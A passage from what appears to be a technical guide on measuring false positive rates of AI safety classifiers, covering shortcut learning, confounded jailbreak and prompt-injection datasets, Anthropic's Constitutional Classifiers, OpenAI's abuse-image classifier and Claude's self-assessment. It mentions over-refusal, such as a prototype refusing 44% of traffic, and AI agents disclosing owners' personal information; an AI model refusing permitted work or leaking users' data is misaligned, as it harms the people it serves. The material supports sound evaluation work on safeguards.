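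DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image most affected the networks' predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

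DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning such shortcuts, did no better on images from the new hospitals. The images from scientific papers might have shown unusually obvious disease, so the team recounted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

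They also trained networks on the Spanish images, which one research team had published and whose positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the first dataset. Positives and negatives from similar sources can still differ in ways a network can exploit. Here, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

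### Malicious prompts

Researchers who build classifiers to detect malicious prompts often combine data in the same way. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 public datasets totalling 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and ordinary instructions. After he merged two with nearly identical designs, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. For prompts from those 11, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

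Fomin trained probes on a chatbot's activations and tested them in two ways. In the first test, which is the usual one, he mixed all the datasets, trained on four-fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. The AUROC was 0.996. In the second test, he trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. For the four chatbots he studied, the difference between the two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

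On a dataset with only one class, the second test measures performance on an unfamiliar source, giving recall if the data is all harmful and the FPR if it is all benign. On HarmBench, which is all harmful, the probe's recall was 43% when HarmBench was left out of the training data. On some of the benign datasets, its accuracy was close to perfect whether or not it had trained on them. A tester who looked only at those benign datasets would correctly conclude that the FPR was low on ordinary instructions, but could easily miss how much recall depended on familiar sources.

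Single-class datasets don't explain the whole difference. On five datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset being tested. The probe could have learned the typical wording of each dataset's attacks, which wouldn't help with another dataset's attacks. Balancing the classes, reweighting the training examples and training the probe to ignore the source all failed to close the gap.

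### Checking a borrowed pool

The easiest check, as with hard negatives, is to use several pools and report the FPR on each. The pools should differ in ways that real traffic does, such as language, length and subject, so three sets of exam questions add little to one. If the tester needs a single threshold and doesn't know which pool is most like the traffic, the cautious choice is to use the highest threshold that any pool requires and measure recall there. In Karne's experiment, this would mean reporting a recall of 25% for WildGuard rather than 49%.

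A second check is to sample benign transcripts from the pool so that they match the positives in length, language and format. If 60% of the positives are English conversations of more than 50 messages, 60% of the benign sample should be too. This removes the length rule's advantage, because half of the long conversations are now harmless. The FPR on this sample applies to transcripts that resemble the positives in form, so the tester should also report the FPR on the unmatched pool.

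Matching works only if the pool contains suitable transcripts. Karne's pool has no messages longer than 512 tokens, so resampling can't make it suitable for long documents. Matching also covers only the differences the tester thought of. Researchers before DeGrave and colleagues could have matched patients by age and sex and still missed the letters at the edge of the image.

Testers can look for remaining differences by training a simple baseline model to predict the label from surface features alone, such as the number of messages and characters, the language, the punctuation and the presence of code. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out transcripts means that these features don't predict the label. If the baseline reaches 0.95, a harm classifier's AUROC of 0.97 on the same test is very little evidence that it detects harm. Feng and colleagues ran a check of this kind and report that the conversations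 with misbehavior can't easily be identified from length and complexity alone.

Fomin did this check with a model that predicted which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. That shows only that a classifier could use the source, since datasets about different subjects are bound to be distinguishable. To see whether his probes actually used it, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight changed when he removed a dataset from training. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features depended heavily on particular datasets.

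A baseline can also be too weak to detect a difference that a larger model would exploit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up to the work on X-rays, addresses this by testing its baselines before using them on real collections of COVID-19 images. These baselines, called "shortcut detectives", are networks that look for differences in features such as contrast and sharpness, and they had to pass two tests. A tester of harm classifiers could similarly add a known difference, such as an extra blank line in every positive transcript, and confirm that the baseline finds it.

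The most demanding check is to change the source while keeping the label. The tester looks for the two missing entries in the table of four, which are harmless transcripts from the positives' source and harmful ones from the pool's source. Even 50 of each would expose the length rule. If neither exists, the tester can alter the transcripts, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. For example, the tester could put a harmless conversation into the template of the harmful ones, or cut a harmful request down to a single message. If the score follows the template rather than the content, the classifier has learned the source.

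Testing on new sources is also useful, but a good result isn't conclusive. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions in the X-rays differed between positives and negatives in both of their datasets, so a network could use that shortcut and still do well on the new hospitals. A classifier could use length in the same way if the conversations in every harmful collection are longer than those in every benign pool.

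A bad result also doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the source, because the new source may be harder. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on data from the same source as WildJailbreak, one of their test sets. To see whether this had helped, they picked out 412 WildJailbreak prompts least like the training data. HERALD's F1 fell from 98.4 to 95.7 on these prompts. Llama Guard 3 was not trained on that data, but its F1 also fell, from 96.4 to 94.8. So most of HERALD's drop is probably due to harder prompts, and familiarity with the source may account for about one point.

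## Using deployed traffic to estimate false positives

A company that runs a classifier on a live product can use its own traffic instead of borrowing benign transcripts. That traffic has the right mix of languages, lengths and subjects, and for most harms nearly all of it is benign. Nobody has labelled it, but the company can still put an upper limit on the false positive rate without reading any transcripts, and can estimate the rate quite precisely by having people read a few hundred.

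### The flag rate as an upper limit

The flag rate on any set of transcripts is an average of recall and the FPR, weighted by prevalence, so it lies between the two. If recall is at least as high as the flag rate, the FPR can't be higher than the flag rate. An all-positive test set helps check this condition because it gives an estimate of recall. Suppose a classifier flags 190 of 200 harmful transcripts in a test and 1% of live traffic. Its FPR could exceed 1% only if its recall on harmful live traffic were below 1%, which is hard to believe when its recall on the test was 95%.

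This is enough to distinguish classifiers A and B, which both had 95% recall. Of 100,000 transcripts from deployed traffic, A flags 95,000 and B flags 1,094.

The limit is loose when the harm is common. Gemini flagged 17.5% of the random messages from the 19 harmed users' chat logs, so its FPR on them could be at most 17.5%. Measured against the human labels, it was 11.8%. The gap is wide because 8.9% of the messages contained the behaviours, and a good part of the flags were correct.

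An operator who can say how common the harm is at most also gets a lower limit. Even a classifier that catches every harmful transcript can't owe more of its flags to them than their share of the traffic. If prevalence is no higher than p, then

FPR ≥ (flag rate − p) / (1 − p)

When the flag rate is far above any plausible prevalence, the two limits nearly meet, and almost every flag must be wrong.

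### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published flag rates on live traffic for several versions of one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote the training conversations from a list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution" of the title. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The last two columns of the table apply the two limits, on the assumption that at most one item in 1,000 is harmful.

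| System | Published figure for live traffic | Highest FPR | Lowest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for red-teaming | About 44% refused | 44% | 43.9% |
| Improved version, all four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% | 1.74% | 1.64% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38-point rise in refusals | 0.38% | 0.28% |
| Successor | 0.05% flagged | 0.05% | 0% |

It was clear even without labels that the prototype was unusable as a product. The successor's flag rate is so low that harmful requests could account for all of its flags or none of them, so its precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In either case, its FPR is at most one in 2,000.

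Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and compared how many Claude refused with and without the classifiers. The increase was about 19 conversations, or 0.38% of the sample. If these were simply 19 new refusals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 0.6%, so 0.6% is a safer upper limit. The increase omits benign conversations that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway, so the limit applies only to benign conversations in which the classifiers turned an answer into a refusal.

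Sharma and colleagues call the 0.38% an increase in the false positive rate, although nobody had checked that the 19 conversations were harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the successor, describes both 0.38% and 0.05% as refusal rates "on harmless queries", whereas the papers describe them as rates on production traffic. The web page's wording doesn't make the classifiers look better than they are, because if their recall is reasonable, the true FPR can only be lower than the flag rate. But a reader could easily conclude that somebody had sorted the harmless queries from the harmful ones.

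The same web page reports an 87% drop from the original system to the new one, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals per conversation among the chat service's free and Pro users, with a constitution about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the system flagged in December 2025, in traffic to a newer model, with a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon. It comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. Rates per conversation are usually higher than rates per query.

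Cunningham and colleagues also give production refusal rates for four systems that they built themselves, including their own version of the previous generation.

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% |
| Successor (a probe, then a classifier) | 0.050% |

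By this comparison, the drop is about a third rather than 87%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. But the final system was much cheaper to run and the hardest to break, which are good reasons to choose it.

The successor's probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the second classifier. The probe's own FPR is therefore at most about 5.5%, but its false positives don't affect the user if the second classifier clears them. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passes on is flagged in the end.

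An upper limit on the average FPR only weakly limits the FPR for any small group of users. If 1% of conversations are about chemistry, an overall rate of 0.38% could still mean that 38% of them are refused. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

### Positive-unlabelled estimation

To estimate the FPR rather than only set a limit on it, an operator can combine the positive test set with the unlabelled traffic. This setting, which statisticians call positive-unlabelled, is common in biology, where an experiment can show that a protein is an enzyme, but a failed experiment doesn't show that it isn't one. In *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) worked out how to correct the usual scores when researchers treat the unlabelled examples as negatives.

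Their correction rests on three things:

- The labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Harmful transcripts in the test set must look like harmful transcripts in the traffic, with the same mix of blatant and subtle cases.
- The operator knows α, the share of the unlabelled traffic that is positive.
- The operator knows β, the share of the "positive" test set that really is positive. It is 1 if every label is right.

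Let R be the share of the test set that the classifier flags and F the share of the traffic that it flags. Each is a mixture of the true rates:

R = β × TPR + (1 − β) × FPR

F = α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

The second line is the equation for a contaminated benign pool again. Solving the pair gives

TPR = ((1 − α) × R − (1 − β) × F) / (β − α)

FPR = (β × F − α × R) / (β − α)

With a clean test set, β is 1 and the second formula becomes (F − α × R) / (1 − α). Here is the result for a classifier that flags 95% of a clean test set and 1% of traffic.

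| Assumed prevalence in traffic (α) | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 0.91% |
| 0.5% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | −0.92% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the last row shows that one of the inputs is wrong. Either fewer than 2% of the transcripts are harmful, or the classifier catches much less than 95% of the harm in real traffic.

Wrong labels in the test set mostly affect recall. Suppose 10% of the test transcripts are actually benign, the classifier flags 85% of the test set, and α is 0.5%. The corrected recall is 94%, because most of the apparent misses were benign transcripts that the classifier correctly didn't flag. The corrected FPR is 0.53%, the same as for the clean test set in the table.

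The random sampling assumption is the most likely to fail, because positive transcripts from volunteers, simulated users or red-teamers aren't a random sample of the harm in deployed traffic. If the classifier's recall on real harm were 50% rather than 95%, the FPR at α = 0.5% would be 0.75% instead of 0.53%. That error is tolerable for many purposes, but a bad guess at α can cause a much larger one.

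Methods for estimating α from the data need an assumption of their own. Correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so α × TPR is at most F, and α is at most F / TPR. Each threshold gives such a limit. If a very strict threshold flags 0.1% of traffic and half of the positives, α can be no higher than 0.2%. An operator who uses the lowest of these limits as an estimate of α is assuming that the classifier makes no false positives at some threshold. This may be nearly true if the classifier gives its highest scores only to positives, but it is false if the classifier routinely gives equally high scores to harmless transcripts, such as fiction about poison. The operator can't tell from the traffic alone which is the case.

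One comparison works without α. Subtracting the two mixtures gives

R − F = (β − α) × (TPR − FPR)

The factor β − α depends on the data, not the classifier. Among classifiers run on the same test set and traffic, the one with the largest gap between R and F therefore also has the largest gap between recall and the FPR. Ramola and colleagues prove this for balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and 1 − FPR. They show that the threshold with the highest uncorrected balanced accuracy also has the highest true balanced accuracy, whereas choosing a threshold by uncorrected accuracy or F1 can lead to the wrong one. A developer with only harmful transcripts could therefore add unlabelled traffic and compare classifiers by the gap between R and F, which is zero for a classifier that flags everything. However, this gap gives a point of FPR the same weight as a point of recall, and in traffic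 where harm is rare, an operator would usually give up several points of recall to avoid one point of FPR.

### From the flag rate to prevalence

Operators who use a classifier to estimate how common a harm is run the problem in the other direction. Rearranging the flag-rate equation gives

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, under the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. For a classifier with 90% recall that flags 1% of traffic, the answer depends almost entirely on the FPR:

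| FPR | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11% |
| 0.5% | 0.56% |
| 0.9% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0% |

An operator who has tested only on positives can't tell whether one conversation in 90 is harmful or none are. Recall affects the estimated share of harmful conversations much less. With an FPR of 0.5%, lowering recall from 90% to 60% raises the estimate from 0.56% to 0.84%.

A rough measurement of the FPR doesn't help much either. Suppose the operator tests the classifier on 1,000 benign transcripts and it flags five. The estimated FPR is 0.5%, but the 95% interval is roughly 0.2% to 1.2%, so the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%. An FPR from a borrowed pool can be even worse, because if the pool is harder than the traffic and gives an FPR of 1.2%, the formula returns a negative prevalence.

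A change in prevalence is easier to estimate than prevalence itself. If recall and the FPR stay the same, a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 1.2% means that prevalence rose by 0.2 / (recall − FPR) percentage points. With 90% recall, this is 0.22 points whether the FPR is 0% or 1%. An operator could therefore report that a harm is growing without knowing how common it is. But the FPR may change. In exam season, a classifier for biological weapons might flag more harmless homework, and the higher flag rate would look like a rise in misuse.

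### Reviewing only the flagged transcripts

Given recall and the flag rate, the formulas above leave one equation with two unknowns, prevalence and the FPR. Someone has to read some transcripts to determine these two values. Most operators reasonably start with the flagged transcripts, because these are where the harm is.

Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged ones and find that 200 are harmful. Precision is therefore about 40%. The other 60% is the share of flags that are wrong, not the FPR.

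Mixing up the two figures causes serious errors when a researcher uses one to correct a prevalence estimate. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether AI agents had disclosed personal information about their owners on Moltbook, a social network for agents. They found disclosures by 34.6% of the 10,659 agents in their sample, who had written 44,588 posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a similar judge flags 5,000 of the posts, reviewers find 20% of the flags wrong, and recall is 90%.

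With 1,000 false positives among about 40,000 harmless posts, the FPR would be about 2.5%. Putting 2.5% into the formula gives the correct prevalence for these numbers, about 10% of posts. An FPR of 20% would give a negative prevalence, because the judge flagged only 11.2% of the posts.

The choice of denominator also affects counts of agents. The agents wrote about four posts each on average. If one wrongly flagged post is enough to count an agent as leaking, and errors are independent, an FPR of 2.5% would wrongly count about 10% of the agents with four harmless posts, and an FPR of 20% would wrongly count 59%. How far to trust a figure such as 34.6% therefore depends partly on which denominator the judge's false positive rate uses.

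A review of flagged transcripts does give the FPR if the operator also knows how much traffic there was and that harm is rare in it. The share of all traffic that is wrongly flagged is

flag rate × (1 − precision) = 0.5% × 0.6 = 0.3%

The FPR is the share of all traffic that is benign but flagged, divided by the benign share of the traffic. If between 0.2% and 1% of conversations are harmful, the FPR is between 0.301% and 0.303%. Even if a tenth were harmful, the FPR would be only 0.33%. Operators nearly always know their flag rate, so a company that publishes its precision could also publish a good estimate of its FPR without further measurement.

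### Reviewing both sides

To find what the classifier missed, reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose they read 1,000 of these and find nothing harmful.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | About 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

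Finding none in 1,000 still allows a true share of up to about 0.3%, which is how the last entry gets to 3,000. The two rates then come out very differently:

FPR = 3,000 / (995,000 to 998,000) = about 0.30%

recall = 2,000 / (2,000 to 5,000) = 40% to 100%

The FPR estimate is precise, with a range of about 0.28% to 0.32% after allowing for the uncertainty from the 500 flagged conversations, which is most of the total. The data barely constrain recall, because a few thousand missed harmful conversations would be a tiny part of the unflagged traffic but would outnumber the ones the classifier caught. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to read more than 13,000 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one.

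An all-positive test set can be used to estimate recall but not the FPR. If the classifier caught 95% of such a set, and the set resembles the harm in the traffic, then the 2,000 harmful conversations it flagged are 95% of the total and it missed about 105. The traffic review can't confirm or refute this, because 105 in 995,000 is far too few to show up in a sample of 1,000. The operator has to take the FPR from the traffic and recall from the test set, and state that the recall estimate depends on how closely the test set resembles the harm in the traffic.

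Estimating recall takes less reading if reviewers sample conversations that score just below the threshold, where missed harm is likely to be concentrated, instead of sampling all conversations at random. Suppose 20,000 conversations have scores in that range, and reviewers find 25 harmful ones among 500 of them. That implies about 1,000 misses, so recall can be no higher than about 67%. This method can show that recall is bad but not that it is good, because the classifier may give its lowest scores to the best-disguised harmful conversations.

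#### Verification bias

The reviewers in this example read one in ten flagged conversations and about one in 1,000 unflagged ones. To correct for this imbalance, the operator has to count each reviewed flagged conversation as ten and each reviewed unflagged one as 995 when calculating the rates. Pooling the 1,500 reviewed conversations without these weights would give a recall of 100% (200 of 200) and an FPR of 23% (300 of 1,300), and that FPR is more than 70 times too high.

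Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A biopsy is painful and expensive, so doctors order it mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. Most patients who test negative, whether sick or healthy, are therefore left out of the calculation, which makes the test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. The same bias inflated the combined FPR for the labelled messages from the chat logs.

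If reviewers read no unflagged transcripts, every harmful transcript they find is a true positive and every benign one is a false positive, so the pooled recall and FPR are both 100% regardless of how the classifier performs. Weighting can't correct this because the sample has no unflagged transcripts to weight. Medical studies usually address the problem by giving the definitive test to a random sample of the patients who screened negative, and the review of unflagged conversations does the same for the classifier.

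Reviewer errors also matter, particularly in the unflagged sample. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless conversations harmful, they will report about ten harmful ones in the sample of 1,000. Scaled up to all unflagged traffic, these become nearly 10,000 misses that never happened, and recall appears to be about 17%. A second person should therefore read every unflagged conversation that the first marks as harmful. There will be few of them, so this adds very little work.

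Live blocking complicates the review further. When a classifier stops a conversation, reviewers see only what came before the stop, and they may not be able to tell where it was going. A user who is wrongly blocked may also rephrase the question five times and produce five more flags. A shadow deployment avoids both problems, but it leaves harmful requests unblocked unless another safeguard is running.

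### OpenAI's image classifier

Two companies published evaluations in the autumn of 2026 that draw on live traffic, and each omits different information. On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released a model card, a public document on a model's design and performance, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier is for new images, since platforms can already recognise known ones by comparing digital fingerprints. It classifies images rather than transcripts, but the arithmetic is the same.

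The card has separate sections for offline evaluation on a fixed collection and online evaluation on live traffic. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases to train and evaluate the classifier. They single out the card's finding that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

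The online evaluation used images that people had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second estimate follows from the first. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

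The figures give some information about the FPR, though not its absolute level. All of the flags that disappeared were wrong, so the number of false positives must have fallen by at least 48%. The exact fall depends on the old tool's precision: if 10% of its flags were correct, false positives fell by 53%, and if 40% were correct, they fell by 80%. In either case, OpenAI's reviewers would look at about half as many images for the same number of discoveries.

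The online comparison can't measure recall. "Roughly the same number" compares the new tool with the old one, and both could miss the same images. If the old tool was also poor at recognising abuse of Black children, the new one could match its count and leave the gap unchanged. Nobody looking at live traffic would notice, because the missed images aren't in the review queue. Exposing the gap required a collection of known cases with tags. The offline result is also uncertain, because past cases may differ from what people upload now, so Rodriguez and colleagues make their warning conditional on the test set being "true to life".

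Newsroom America gives one result from each of three outside companies that also tried the classifier. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The 72% is the precision of the most confident flags, and precision for all flags would probably be lower. The one in four is not quite a precision, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose image was rightly flagged. The 90% is recall for one kind of image. None of the three is an FPR, but fal could calculate one by combining the 72% with its flag rate. For example, if the high-confidence signal flagged one image in 10,000 and 28% of those flags were wrong, the FPR would be about 0.003%.

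### When another classifier supplies the labels

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to label live conversations, used at Anthropic, in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

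On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier decided what counted as positive, the 78% measures how far one language model agrees with another rather than recall.

There is a lot to be said for this. People can't read hundreds of thousands of private conversations, and a reference classifier can. It is also a sensible way to compare ten versions of the self-assessment instruction with one another. But reference labels can hide several kinds of error:

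- A harmful conversation that both systems miss counts as a true negative.
- A harmless conversation that both systems flag counts as a true positive.
- A harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive.

There is evidence that the last of these happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the reference classifier was among those methods, some of the system's most valuable flags would have raised its measured FPR.

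A hypothetical example shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose the reference classifier flags 10,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations, and 4,000 of those 10,000 are actually harmful. Self-assessment flags 7,800 of the 10,000, including 3,800 of the harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the remaining 990,000, or 9,900, including 500 harmful conversations that the reference classifier missed. Now suppose the reference classifier missed either 1,000 or 6,000 harmful conversations in total.

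| | It missed 1,000 | It missed 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported recall | 78% | 78% |
| Reported FPR | 1% | 1% |
| True recall | 86% | 43% |
| True FPR | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The published figures would be identical in both cases, although self-assessment is better than reported at catching harm in one and much worse in the other. The true FPR is higher than reported in both, because the 4,000 harmless conversations that both systems flagged count as successes. The true FPR barely changes between the columns because, as in the two-sided review, benign conversations vastly outnumber everything else.

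Two language models may well make the same mistakes, particularly if the same company trained them on similar data. Very high agreement between them would then be weak evidence of accuracy. If one model labels a polite, well-formatted request for a phishing email as harmless, the other may do so too.

People can correct the reference labels without reading much by drawing a random sample from each of four groups: conversations flagged by both systems, by only the reference classifier, by only self-assessment, and by neither. Weighting each group by its size, as in the two-sided review, gives estimates of the true rates for both systems. The two groups in which the systems disagree are small and quick to check, and they show which system is more often right. The group that neither system flagged is by far the largest, and reading a few hundred of its conversations is least likely to find one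 that should have been flagged.

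## How many benign transcripts are needed and which scores to report

The rarer the harm, the lower the false positive rate has to be. For a rare harm, a few hundred benign transcripts are too few to confirm that the rate is low enough, and some popular scores would hardly change if the rate were a hundred times too high.

### Precision when one message in 10,000 is harmful

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a million messages would include 100 positive ones, and a classifier with 95% recall would catch 95 of them. Its precision depends almost entirely on the FPR.

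| FPR | False positives per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

On a test set that is half positive and half benign, the same classifier with an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 99% (95 / 96). Its precision is lower in deployment only because there are 9,999 benign messages for every positive one.

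OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the prevalence it reports. If a classifier produced the 0.01% figure, for example, an FPR of 0.005% would account for half of it.

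An operator can work backwards from the precision it needs. For a target precision q at prevalence π, the highest tolerable FPR is

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − q) / q

If half of the flags should be correct, the last factor is 1, and the FPR can be no higher than about recall times prevalence, or 0.0095% here. If one correct flag in ten is enough, the FPR can be as high as 0.086%. Improving recall helps little. With an FPR of 1%, raising recall from 95% to 100% would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

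One correct flag in ten may be acceptable if a trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation and the harm is a possible suicide, but it would be a terrible rate for banning accounts automatically.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on n benign transcripts and it flags none of them. The estimated FPR is zero, but the true rate could be above zero and the tester lucky. If the true rate is f and the verdicts are independent, the probability of seeing no false positives is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

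(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

f ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − f) ≈ −f for small f. With 300 transcripts, the exact bound is 0.99%, so the approximation is very good. A classifier with a higher FPR would have flagged at least one of the 300 more than 95% of the time.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean result on 300 benign transcripts supports the claim that the FPR is below 1%, and a clean result on 30,000 supports "below 0.01%". (A two-sided 95% interval, like those given earlier for recall on SimpleSafetyTests, has a slightly higher upper limit of about 3.8 / n.)

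Drug researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that the drug doesn't cause the effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed. The rule of three has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which adds that it also applies to subgroups such as an age range. For a classifier, finding no false positives in 3,000 benign transcripts supports an overall FPR below 0.1%. But if only 60 of those transcripts are about chemistry, the bound for chemistry is 5%.

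If the classifier does flag some benign transcripts, the tester needs more of them to support the same claim.

| False positives found | 95% upper bound | Transcripts needed for "below 1%" | Transcripts needed for "below 0.01%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 475 | 47,500 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 780 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1,700 | 170,000 |

The first row is a minimum, and a test of that size will often fail to support a claim that is true. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.5% satisfies "below 1%", but has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 300 benign transcripts. With 2,000 transcripts, up to 12 flags would still support the claim, and the classifier would have about a 79% chance of staying within that limit.

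Estimating a low rate takes far more transcripts than showing that it is below some limit. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of false positives, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% of the estimate requires about 100 of them. At an FPR of 0.01%, that takes about a million benign transcripts. This is practical only with deployed traffic, where the operator can have people read just the flagged transcripts.

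### Near-duplicates and shared templates

The rule of three assumes that the classifier's errors on different transcripts are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 harmless prompts and has a language model produce ten variants of each. If the classifier always gives all variants of a prompt the same label, the 300 transcripts contain only 30 independent trials, and finding no false positives supports a rate "below 10%" rather than "below 1%".

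Usually the variants' verdicts are similar but not identical. Survey statisticians measure the similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the verdicts within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With groups of m transcripts, the effective sample size is approximately

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For the 300 variants, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective n of about 158 and an upper bound of 1.9%. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective n falls to about 55 and the upper bound rises to 5.5%.

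A tester who has found no false positives can't estimate ρ from the verdicts, because they are all the same. The cautious choice is to set n to the number of independent groups. A group might be a template, source document, user or conversation, depending on how the tester built the set. Exact duplicates, which affected nearly half the records in CASCADE's test set, should count once.

When a test produces some false positives, the tester can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) samples many responses to each question and calculates its standard errors with a hierarchical bootstrap over questions. This method repeatedly draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, resamples the responses to each, and measures how much the score varies. Treating every response as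 independent would make the results look more certain than they are. When a test produces no false positives, the bootstrap is useless because every resample also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three, applied to the number of groups, still gives a sensible answer.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share classified information, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from NNSA examples.

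The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Anthropic wrote that this suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of benign prompts, but their share follows from the three percentages. If p is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

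0.948 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 0.962

so p = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Only about 27% of the prompts were benign. Anthropic refers to "hundreds" of prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. If there were 300, about 81 were benign, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the FPR at 3.7%.

Even this bound may be too low. Prompts generated from the same NNSA examples may be near-duplicates. Anthropic also repeatedly tested and refined the classifier to improve precision. If the final test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the classifier had already been adjusted to get them right.

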